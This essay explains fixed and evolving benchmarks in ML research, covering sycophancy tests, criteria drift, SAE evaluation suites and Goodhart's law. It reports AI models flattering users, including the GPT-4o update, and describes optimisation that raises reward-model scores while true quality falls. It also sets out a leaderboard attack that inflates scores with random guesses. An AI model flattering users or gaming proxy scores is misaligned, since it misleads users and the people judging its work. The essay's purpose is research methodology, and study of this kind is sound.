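# Fixed and evolving benchmarks in research, and the over-optimisation of targets

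## What does it mean to fix a benchmark or let it evolve?

In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of test cases and a rule for scoring them. Researchers run a system on the cases, compute a score, and use it to compare systems or to tell whether a change to a system improved it. People often use the word more broadly. Koyejo notes in *Compass and certificate* that it can also mean the public comparison built on the scores, and sometimes the threshold on which a decision depends.

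Research teams usually need a benchmark before they understand their problem well. A benchmark is fixed if the team keeps its cases, criteria and scoring the same throughout the research, and evolving if the team adds to them or revises them along the way.

### A team with 500 questions

Suppose a team wants to make a language model less sycophantic, meaning less likely to agree with a user's false belief. The team writes 500 factual questions in which the user states a wrong answer (for example, that the capital of Australia is Sydney) and asks what the model thinks. The score is the share of questions on which the model does not go along with the wrong answer. After a few weeks of training the score has risen, but when somebody pastes in a bad essay, the model calls it brilliant.

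The construct is the property the team wants to measure, in this case sycophancy. The benchmark is the 500 questions and their scoring rule, which may cover the construct well or badly. A criterion is a stated standard for judging an output good or bad, such as "The response does not endorse the user's wrong answer", and a rubric is a list of criteria. This benchmark is the team's target benchmark (called a "hill-climbing benchmark" in some papers) because the team is trying to raise the score on it. A careful team also keeps a held-out benchmark, which it does not use to develop or choose methods, so that it can check whether gains carry over. This team did not keep one, but a set of essays to review would have served well.

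Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set up a real version of this arrangement with AI agents as the researchers. The agents tried to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of other models, including sycophancy, which the paper defines much as the imaginary team does, as caving to a user's stated belief. For each misbehaviour, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five target benchmarks and never saw the held-out one. The human researchers then wanted to run two further tests, one on larger models and one with an open-ended auditing tool called Petri. To decide which method to test, they picked the leading candidate with the best held-out score. A benchmark stops being held-out once a team uses it to make a choice like this. As the paper acknowledges, the held-out benchmark became a validation set for that choice,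 which left Petri as the real test because nobody had selected anything on it.

Training on the 500 questions may not also reduce the flattery. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's internal activations on arithmetic and simple factual prompts, and took the average difference between responses that showed a behaviour and responses that did not. They then added multiples of that difference back into the model as it ran. Adding the difference for agreement with false claims increased that agreement and left praise of the user almost unchanged. Adding the difference for praise increased praise and left agreement almost unchanged. The pattern held in three models from two families. The experiment changed activations directly, so ordinary training might still move both behaviours together, but a team can't assume that it will. A team would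 not have learned this from the early literature. According to *FIGS* (2026), the studies that first defined sycophancy in language models mainly measured whether an answer or opinion shifted, and did not score flattery separately.

### What exactly changes

After the essay, the team wants to change the benchmark. It could change the cases, the criteria or scoring, or the range of situations covered. These changes affect the scores differently, though people tend to call them all "updating the benchmark".

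Changing only the cases means writing 500 new questions of the same kind. The score still means the same thing, though it may change because the new questions may be harder. In the best-known trial of this, cited by Koyejo, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. Accuracy fell by eleven to fourteen percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. It is also necessary to check that the new questions are of the same kind, since small differences in wording can matter. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user's input is phrased as a question instead of an assertion.

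A change of criteria or scoring can produce a new number from the very same transcripts. One of the tests in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) has the user push back on an answer, and counts only "regressive" changes, from a correct answer to an incorrect one. A team that counted every change of answer would also pick up the cases where the user's pushback led the model to correct itself, and would report more sycophancy from identical behaviour. Vennemeyer and colleagues restrict their count in another way: they include only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that ignorance does not pass for sycophancy. If the imaginary team adopted that filter halfway through, some of its 500 questions would drop out. At least it could rescore its old outputs, provided it had kept them. (Standards can also shift without anyone deciding to change them, as people look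 at the outputs they are grading; this is called criteria drift.)

Widening the range of situations changes what the score measures. ELEPHANT, another sycophancy benchmark, moved from factual correctness to what its developers call social sycophancy, the excessive preservation of a user's self-image. If the imaginary team similarly adds essays, it will have no old essay reviews to rescore. Combining the scores can also mislead readers. If the model scores 90 on the questions and 40 on the essays, the equally weighted average is 65. A reader who sees 90 one month and 65 the next will conclude that the model got worse, although the model is the same and the team has just learned how it does on essays.

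In practice, teams make these changes through four kinds of revision:

| Revision | In the sycophancy project | Effect on earlier scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding a benchmark | Keep the 500 questions and report a separate score for essay feedback | The old series continues; the new one has no history |
| Refreshing cases | Write 500 new factual questions to the same recipe | Same meaning, but the level may shift with difficulty |
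| Repairing errors | Correct a question whose answer key is wrong | Some were wrong; the team can often rescore them |
| Replacing the whole | Drop the questions and test long conversations about users' own work | They belong to a different test |

*Don't Blame The Preferences* uses separate benchmarks for factual answers, agreement with opinions and social sycophancy, so that a gain on one cannot hide a loss on another.

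Repair is often the most harmless of the four, but some changes that are called repairs are large. Many sycophancy benchmarks use a second language model as the judge, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* relays the concern that developers typically never check such judges against human perception of the behaviour. Suppose the imaginary team checked its judge this way and found that it disagreed with people. The team would call the fix a repair, even though it might change every score the team had reported and which behaviour counts as sycophantic.

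### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

The flattered essay came to light by accident. A different trouble comes from the training itself, and economists met it first.

In the early 1970s central banks increasingly tried to control inflation by steering the quantity of money. Of the several measures of that quantity, each country tended to choose the one that had so far tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart recalls that some of this was to be expected after the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures that the banks had picked as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure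 is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous aside, and says that he based it on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Outside economics, Hoskin (1996) wrote in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern then gave the law its popular form in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes between students less well the more everyone expects them to get one.

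Strathern's version is easier to remember, but it claims too much. The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* objects that it can't be right as a general rule, and points out that Goodhart himself advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting. His advice is evidence of what he believed, but it doesn't prove that targets work. Still, Goodhart's own wording is more useful for benchmarks, because it concerns a relationship between two quantities. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that the relationship may be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Before the imaginary team began training, models that did well on its 500 questions may have flattered people less. Once the team trains on the score, the old data no longer support that inference, and someone has to check whether the relationship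 still holds.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe over-optimisation as using a metric to improve a system to such an extent that further optimisation is ineffective or harmful. For a benchmark, this means raising the target's score past the point where the construct improves with it. The 500 questions leave plenty of room for that. In every one of them the user is wrong, so a model that learned to contradict whatever the user claims would get a perfect score. It would also contradict every user who was right. Early in training the score and the construct might well rise together, as the model stops caving. Past some point the score could keep rising only because the model had become contrary. (Over-optimisation has several variants, and some of them have a worked-out mathematics.)

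The flattered essays show a gap in coverage rather than over-optimisation. The 500 questions never covered essays, and this would have been true even if nobody had optimised anything. The two problems can look alike, since in both cases a model that isn't good gets a good score. But adding essays to the benchmark would fill the gap and do nothing about the contrariness, which calls for questions where the user is right.

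### Guiding the work, or judging the result

How much a flawed score matters depends on what the team does with it. In 1967 the philosopher Michael Scriven named two such uses, formative and summative evaluation. Johnson and Dick (2012), in *Evaluation in Instructional Design*, trace the distinction to new textbooks and teaching methods that schools had received at a cost of millions of dollars. Evaluators found out too late that many students had learned very little, because they compared the new curricula with the traditional ones only after the new ones were finished.

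Formative evaluation takes place while people are still developing something, to help them improve it. Summative evaluation usually takes place at or near the end, to help someone decide whether to adopt or trust the result. Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, repeat an analogy from the evaluator Robert Stake, in which the cook tasting the soup is formative and the guests tasting the same soup is summative. They stress that the two differ in purpose and that any test can serve either one.

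Suppose the imaginary team has two training methods. The model gives in on 150 of the 500 questions with method A and on 90 with method B. That gap of twelve percentage points is far larger than chance would produce on 500 questions, so the team has good reason to prefer B and build on it. For this choice, it hardly matters whether the questions are harder or easier than what real users ask. Now suppose the team writes in its release notes that the model gives in to users only 18 per cent of the time. The test doesn't support that claim, because its 500 questions don't resemble the essays that users bring.

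Koyejo calls these two uses of a score the compass and the certificate. In the ImageNet retest, the old ranking was still reliable for choosing between models, but the old accuracy figures were off by more than ten points. Koyejo also cites interviews by Hardy and colleagues (2025) with people who use benchmarks at work, all of whom used them to compare models. Academics thought public benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress, whereas people in product and policy roles often judged the same benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions. A team that misreads a formative signal loses a training cycle, but a wrong verdict exposes users who had no part in the measurement to a system that isn't ready.

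Koyejo adds that formative work "runs fine on a rough signal". Scriven would have objected, because he considered it a fallacy that formative evaluation may be less rigorous. He argued that sloppy measurement leads to wrong corrections in mid-course. The two positions are closer than they sound if "rough" applies only to the level of the score. The team can still choose correctly between A and B when both scores are too high or too low, as long as the scores rank the methods in the right order. If the 500 questions favour method B when it produces more flattery than A, they mislead the team about sycophancy even as a guide to its own work.

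In a public case similar to the running example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report, the company's offline evaluations had not caught the problem before release, and the testers had instructions to focus on tone and style but no explicit ones about sycophancy. Good results on those evaluations did not establish that the model was fit to release.

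A fixed benchmark makes results comparable and commits a team to its test in advance. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) is otherwise critical of benchmark culture, but it grants that fixed items and stable scoring support reproducibility. Results from March and October are then results on the same test. A team that names its test before it has any results also cannot later pick the test on which its favourite method does best. But the paper adds that a test keeps its value only while its scores still represent the construct, and a team that fixes its benchmark also fixes whatever it believed about the construct at the start. An evolving benchmark allows the team to correct that belief. OpenAI chose this course after the GPT-4o episode, when it undertook in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to keep expanding its evaluations. The imaginary team would do the same by adding essays,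 but it would have no essay scores from before the change for comparison.

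## Why does the first benchmark leave things out?

The imaginary team left essays out of its 500 questions, though it might have thought of them in an afternoon, since flattery is an obvious part of sycophancy. Thinking harder at the start could prevent omissions like this one, but people can't write down some standards until they have seen what the system produces. That is the strongest argument for letting benchmarks evolve instead of planning them more carefully and then keeping them fixed.

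### Nine practitioners and a hundred tweets

The best-known evidence for this comes from a trial of EvalGen, a tool for checking a language model's outputs automatically. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues built the tool and reported the trial in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). The user gives EvalGen the prompt under test, and GPT-4 suggests criteria in plain language, which the user can edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks that pass or fail an output. Some are short Python functions, and others are prompts for a language model to judge the output. While these run, the user grades a sample of outputs as good or bad. EvalGen keeps the check for each criterion that agrees best with the user's grades.

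Nine people from industry who had built systems on language models tried it. In the supplied task, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence, without extracting hashtags as entities. Participants had up to 40 minutes to assemble a set of checks while thinking aloud. Seven asked for suggested criteria before grading anything, and two graded some outputs first.

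Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a type of bad output they hadn't thought of. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two participants, for example, required the extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with even one entity that wasn't. After seeing how often this happened, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

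The model was told not to extract hashtags, but it sometimes copied one whole and sometimes turned #Nike into Nike. The instruction doesn't make clear whether the second is a mistake. One participant wanted nothing taken from a hashtag, while another accepted Nike as long as the # was removed. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the # character and so matched only the second participant's grades. A third participant, puzzling over the same rule, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

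Several participants realised that they needed to change earlier grades. One twice gave a bad grade to an output that they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. (Labels that no longer match anyone's standards cause a separate problem once a team uses them as evaluation data.) At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the checks matched their grades, and the ratings ranged from 1 to 6. Shankar and colleagues attributed the low ratings mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria.

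The 2024 paper *Who Validates the Validators?* found that people need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but that grading the outputs helps them define the criteria. The paper calls this criteria drift, and concludes that it is "impossible to completely determine" the criteria before people have judged some of the outputs.

Observing nine people for one sitting each is enough to show that drift happens, but "impossible" is a much stronger claim. The participants had not written the prompt, so they may have been discovering things that its owner already knew. Most of them also started from GPT-4's list of criteria, so some of their revisions may have been ordinary corrections to somebody else's draft. The sessions were also too short to show whether criteria settle down. Shankar and colleagues anticipated this objection and doubt that more time would help, because the criteria changed to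 fit the particular outputs on the screen, and new outputs would bring new changes. They compare this to courts of law, where standards never fully settle because cases keep arriving. This is plausible, but 40 minutes of observation can't test it. Even the more modest claim matters to a research team, because it means that criteria written on the first day will probably need revising.

### Better criteria, or criteria that fit the model?

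Some kinds of criteria drift are much more valuable than others. A participant who adds a criterion after seeing an unexpected error has learned something about the task. If a participant relaxes "all" to "most" because the model keeps breaking the rule, they may have learned that the rule was too strict, or they may just have got used to the model breaking it.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria people wrote before and after seeing outputs. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had once sought help from a dietitian or tutor. Each participant read three prompts from one field, such as a request for breakfast advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three model-written answers to each prompt and could refine their criteria or add more. The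 study also gave five language models the same task.

The experts anticipated many requirements before seeing any answers. Dietitians, for example, set minimum amounts of protein and limits on added sugar. They still found things to add. After reading an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one wrote that answers about weight loss should not include either. Probably no one could have listed every unsuitable diet beforehand.

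Other changes are harder to count as discoveries. The dietitians wrote an average of 4.2 criteria about understandable wording after seeing the answers, and none before. They wrote 2.6 criteria about asking the client follow-up questions before seeing the answers, but only 0.6 new or revised ones afterwards. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that concrete outputs may have narrowed people's attention. All the groups converged on features visible in the answers, such as bulleted lists and an encouraging tone. The language models were the most extreme. They mostly turned whatever the answers contained into criteria and did not add criteria for what was missing.

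The study confirms that criteria drift occurs outside software, but it leaves open how much of the drift is overfitting to a handful of outputs. Everybody saw the prompt first and the answers second, and no comparison group spent the second period thinking without any answers, so some of the late criteria may simply reflect extra time. The researchers also didn't test which set of criteria gives more reliable scores.

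Two tools from 2026 build on the EvalGen finding without retesting it. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) assumes that users discover criteria from outputs, and *RubricCraft* (2026) names EvalGen as its closest precedent. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) uses a control that the EvalGen study lacked. People rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves, and the researchers used the change in a control idea's rating to estimate how far the raters' standards had moved. Without such a control, researchers would find it difficult to separate a change in the raters from a change in what they are rating.

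### Sparse autoencoders and their first measures

Whole research fields can start with a benchmark that leaves things out. A well-documented case is alignment research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers use to look for recognisable concepts in a language model's internal activity.

At any given layer, that activity is a long list of numbers, *x*. An SAE converts it into a much longer list, *h*, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it. The entries of *h* are called latents. The hope is that each latent stands for one feature, such as "this text is about a mammal". In its basic form, training minimises

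$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\lambda\|h\|_1$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt list. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the latents and so pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much sparsity is worth in units of error.

Researchers judged finished SAEs by the same two qualities, sparsity and reconstruction. They measured sparsity by counting how many latents are active at once. They measured reconstruction by either the squared error or "loss recovered", a score for how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's rebuilt activity replaces the real activity. Suppose the model's prediction loss is normally 2, rises to 8 when the activity is set to zero, and is 2.3 with the SAE's version. The SAE has then recovered 5.7 of the 6 points of added loss, or 95 per cent.

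Sparsity and reconstruction were reasonable measures to start with, because anyone could compute them without knowing a language model's true features, which nobody knows. But Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with unlimited latents could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one latent active at a time, yet explain nothing, because it would just be a giant lookup table.

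Feature absorption, which Chanin and others described in 2024, is a less obvious flaw. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a "mammal" latent and a "pig" latent has to switch on both for a text about a pig. But if the pig latent also encodes that the animal is a mammal, the mammal latent can stay off for pigs. The SAE then rebuilds the activity just as well with one active latent instead of two, so it scores better on the original measures. Yet anyone who uses the mammal latent to find texts about mammals will miss the ones about pigs. In practice, a latent for "starts with S" might fire on 95 per cent of such words and fail on the rest for no apparent reason.

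When Karvonen and colleagues adapted an existing test for absorption, they inspected latents by hand and found that the test missed cases where absorption was partial or shared by several latents. They changed the test to catch these cases, so the criterion for absorption also changed after people had looked at examples.

### What SAEBench added

SAEBench keeps the original trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as one of eight tests:

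| Test | What it checks |
| --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text from the rebuilt activity, at a given sparsity |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent and then predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can identify a concept such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | Whether the main latents for a first letter miss words that other latents have taken over |
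| RAVEL | Whether an edit can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes knowledge of biology and spares other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents removes, say, gender bias from a classifier of professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the latents for one class damages only that class's classifier |

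Karvonen and colleagues ran the tests on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Gains on the original measures carried over only partly to these tests. The oldest design had the worst reconstruction, and all six newer designs also beat it on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. A researcher who used the original measures to choose a newer design over the oldest would therefore have got better results on those four tests too.

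Among the newer designs, the original measures were a poor guide. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns general and specific features at several levels together, rebuilt the activity slightly less well than the two leading designs at the same sparsity. Yet at the levels of sparsity that researchers normally use, it did best on five of the eight tests. Size was also misleading. As SAEs grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, reconstruction generally improved while absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Researchers who watched only the original measures would have had no reason to stop making them bigger. (The result may depend on the language model, because Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear in a much smaller one.)

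SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with each other, so a top ranking is little evidence that an SAE is the right tool for a job. Karvonen and colleagues knew that simpler methods did better on several of their tasks, but kept those tasks to cover more aspects of quality. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites several unfavourable comparisons from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary logistic regression beat classifiers built on SAE latents, including when data were scarce or labels noisy. Wu and colleagues found that prompting steered models better than SAEs did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then reported similar negative results on a safety-relevant classification task, and announced in the report's title that it was "deprioritising SAE research".

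Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, later audited six of its tests. He trained 35 SAEs on artificial data built from 16,384 known features, so he had correct answers to check against, and added a perfect SAE for comparison. SCR and TPP, the two tests SAEBench had introduced, did badly. Even with ten latents deleted, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 50 or more deleted, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores. On a real language model, TPP scores fell during training at those settings, as if training made the SAE worse.

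Sparse probing did better, especially a version added after publication that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Even this version could not reliably distinguish variants of the same design. The steadiest measure in the audit was the old reconstruction error, which had failed to detect absorption.

The audit weakens the case for Matryoshka, since SCR and TPP were two of the five tests it had won. Chanin did not audit the absorption test, because it measures one particular flaw rather than general quality, so the evidence that reconstruction and absorption scores can diverge still stands. His answer key also comes from artificial data, and real language models may behave differently. But SCR and TPP had been part of what he calls the standard SAE evaluation suite for over a year, so a team that adds tests to its benchmark has to check that those tests work.

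### Could a better definition have done the job?

People who prefer fixed benchmarks can reasonably reply that the constructs in these cases were vague. The participants in the EvalGen study had no agreed idea of a good extraction, and the SAE researchers had no agreed idea of a good feature. On this view, researchers should define the construct properly at the start so that the benchmark won't need to change.

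Social scientists have studied this problem for decades as construct validity, which concerns whether a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies social scientists' methods to language models that act as judges. It begins with four levels from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. In the sycophancy project, the background concept is everything people might mean by sycophancy. The systematised concept is the definition the team adopts, perhaps "endorsing a user's false belief, or praising a user's work beyond its merit". The measures are the questions and their scoring rule, and the scores are the results. If the team had written this definition, it would have noticed at once that none of its 500 questions contained any work to praise.

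Much current practice falls short of even this. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how researchers used SummEval, a well-known set of human-rated summaries, to test language models as judges of fluency. SummEval's raters had to judge whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical. Of three later papers, one gave its judge no definition of fluency and another made up its own. The third used the original wording but confused fluency with "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The researchers could have avoided these mistakes without studying any outputs.

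Defining requirements in advance could also have helped with SAEs. Chanin's audit rests on requirements that anybody could have written down: a better SAE should get a better score, and scores should not fall as training proceeds. But SCR and TPP look sensible on paper, and Chanin had to train and score SAEs to discover that the two tests did not meet these requirements.

The theory of construct validity implies the same limit. Chehbouni and colleagues list seven components, taken from Jacobs and Wallach. A team can judge content validity, which is whether the measure covers all relevant aspects of the construct, largely by reading its own definition and test cases. The other six require scores, or experience of using them: whether the scores look plausible, agree with other measures of the same construct, pick up other constructs by mistake, predict related outcomes, support known hypotheses,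 and have acceptable consequences when people rely on them.

Even content validity depends on someone thinking of the relevant aspects. A longer definition could have settled whether "Nike" counts in a tweet that says "#Nike", but only if its writer had thought of hashtags that contain brand names. Such cases are endless, and looking at outputs shows which ones come up. A definition works best for aspects that follow from the construct's meaning or from what experts already know, like the dietitians' limits on sugar.

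Szymanski and colleagues cite long-standing advice that teachers write a rubric before reading any student work, while Shankar and colleagues cite research showing that instructors update their rubrics as common errors appear. A team can do both, and Szymanski and colleagues recommend roughly that. Experts first write criteria from the prompt alone, and later, if the budget allows, go through the outputs slowly for errors and omissions. A team that keeps the original list can show which criteria it added later, which helps if someone suspects it of choosing criteria that favour its own method.

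The team can then test each criterion added late on outputs that weren't used to write it, preferably from a different model. For example, the participants relaxed one rule to say that most, rather than all, extracted entities should be proper nouns. If another model easily gets every entity right, the strict rule was achievable, and the participants had relaxed it to suit GPT-3.5-Turbo.

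## How does optimising against a fixed benchmark make its scores misleading?

Even a benchmark with sound criteria and no gaps becomes less informative once people choose and train models by its scores. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways this happens, which they call variants of Goodhart's law. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high score also selects for luck. In the extremal variant, optimisation leads to unusual outputs for which the score no longer tracks the goal. In the causal variant, someone's intervention breaks the link between score and goal, for example by raising the score directly. In the adversarial variant, somebody with other aims exploits the score. The four often occur together, but they do different amounts of damage and need different remedies.

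### Selecting for luck

Suppose a team tests 150 methods on 1,000 questions, and that every one of the methods would get 70 per cent right in the long run. Their scores will differ anyway, because some methods are luckier than others with these particular questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of this luck, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{1000}}\approx 0.0145,$$

or about 1.45 percentage points. The highest of 150 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.65 standard errors above the mean. The winning method should therefore score about 73.8 per cent, nearly 4 points more than it deserves, although nobody has done anything wrong. On 1,000 new questions it would probably fall back to about 70.

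The excess grows slowly with the number of methods, and would be about 2.2 points with 10 methods and 4.7 with 1,000. The number of questions has a stronger effect, since four times as many would halve the excess.

This calculation assumes that the methods' errors are independent, which is rarely true. A team's 150 methods are usually variations on one model, and they tend to get the same questions right. If the 1,000 questions happen to suit that model, all 150 scores rise together, so only luck that the methods don't share can put one ahead of the others. If the errors of any two methods have a correlation of 0.75, the expected excess is half as large, about 1.9 points. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, saw such a correlation in a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. When they randomly split the test data in two, the scores of the top 50 submissions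 mostly shifted in the same direction. They attributed this to related classifiers that failed on roughly the same cases.

Real methods also differ in quality, so selection finds better methods as well as luckier ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which a score *s* is the sum of true quality *X* and independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed. If the noise averages zero and the mean quality is μ, the expected true quality is

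$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid s]=\mu+(s-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the methods' true accuracies average 70 per cent and vary as much as the noise does, a method that scores 74 per cent has, on average, a true accuracy of 72 per cent. If all the methods are equally good, the variance in true accuracy, Var(*X*), is zero, and the method's entire lead over the average comes from noise.

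Under this formula a higher score always means higher expected quality, so the team should still pick the top scorer and would be wrong only to take its score at face value. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses Goodhart's law as a problem in the theory of AI agents, considers the regressional variant the easiest to beat because one can correct the score with Bayes' rule. But the formula doesn't hold for every kind of noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and noise, and shows that extreme errors can reverse the relationship. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the very highest scores a higher score goes with a worse result. Sampling luck on 1,000 questions is close to normally distributed, so it won't cause this reversal, but a method that scores 99 per cent without doing the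 task might.

### When the team keeps looking

In the example, the team fixed all 150 methods beforehand and looked at the scores once. Teams usually look at one method's score before designing the next. This allows adaptive overfitting, in which repeated choices based on the same test set gradually fit its chance features.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that raises a benchmark score without any machine learning. A competition hides the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits random guesses, keeps the submissions that score above half, and then submits their majority vote. Each submission in the vote agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these slight advantages. With 1,000 questions and 150 random submissions, the vote would score almost 59 per cent on average, while the best single submission would score about 54.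 On any other questions, the vote would average 50 per cent.

An attacker who submits random guesses and combines the ones that score well can raise the score by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of questions. Picking the luckiest single submission gains only about $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. An honest team wouldn't submit random guesses, but a team that tries many small changes and combines the ones that raised the score is doing something similar.

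Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, devised a procedure that allows a team to consult the same held-out data many times. They call it Thresholdout. It works like this:

1. The team chooses a threshold, say one percentage point, and a budget, say ten.
2. For each new method, a program computes accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
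3. If the two differ by less than the threshold, give or take some random noise, the program reports the training accuracy.
4. If they differ by more, the program reports the held-out accuracy with random noise added, and takes one off the budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

A team whose method scores 81.6 per cent on the training data and 81.2 per cent on the held-out data will usually see 81.6, and learns only that the method has not overfitted much. If the scores are 90 and 80 per cent, the team sees a figure close to 80 and has nine such answers left. Noise added to the answers limits how much any single held-out case can affect them (a property called differential privacy), so the team can learn little from them about the chance features of that data set.

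Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer lies within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the budget runs out, however cleverly the team picks its questions. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out cases, but the number of methods that overfit must grow more slowly than the square of the number of cases. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a rival procedure, singles out this second limit.

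The theorem's guarantee requires far more data than a benchmark of ordinary size contains. Suppose the team wants to test 150 methods to within five points, with 95 per cent confidence and a budget of ten. The guarantee then requires about 58 million held-out cases. If the team had fixed the 150 methods in advance, a standard bound would require about 1,740. The constants in the proof are loose, and the procedure may well work with far less data, as it did in a small synthetic experiment by Dwork and colleagues. But the guarantee would not cover a team with 1,000 questions.

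Blum and Hardt get a more practical result by promising less: their mechanism, the Ladder, reports only the best score so far. If a new submission beats the current best by more than a set margin, the program publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With a margin of one point and a current best of 72, a submission that scores 72.6 is reported as 72, and one that scores 73.4 is reported as 73. The best score can rise by a full point at most a hundred times, and every other answer gives the participant almost no new information.

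With high probability, the published best then differs from the true best by no more than the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, even if the participant uses all previous answers to choose each submission. Blum and Hardt also prove that no mechanism can guarantee an error smaller than the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. They offer a version that calculates its own margin for each submission, using the standard error of the difference between that submission and the current best. Under their attack, its scores were only slightly biased, whereas a leaderboard that published every score became badly misleading. On 1,785 real submissions to the Kaggle contest, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system.

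A participant with several accounts can weaken the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also gives no separate score to a method that fails to beat the current best, so a research team can't tell whether its method fell slightly or far short, which teams often want to know during development.

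Blum and Hardt suggest that many people follow the Ladder without knowing it. Someone who consults the test set only to see whether a new model is well above the previous best, and ignores smaller differences, learns about as much as the Ladder would release. This may be one reason repeated use of test sets has often done less harm than the theory allows.

### When more optimisation makes the model worse

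Luck inflates the chosen model's score, but it doesn't make that model worse than its rivals if the random errors in the scores are well behaved. Gao and colleagues studied a more serious failure, in which the score keeps rising while quality falls.

Gao and colleagues worked with reward models. A reward model is a language model trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and developers use its predictions as a score for improving another model. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

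They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the training changes the language model itself so that it writes answers with higher proxy scores. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y)}\right].$$

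Here π(*y*) is the probability that the optimised model gives answer *y*, and π with the subscript "init" is the same probability for the original model. The divergence is zero when the two behave identically. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that these formulas described the gold score *R*:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

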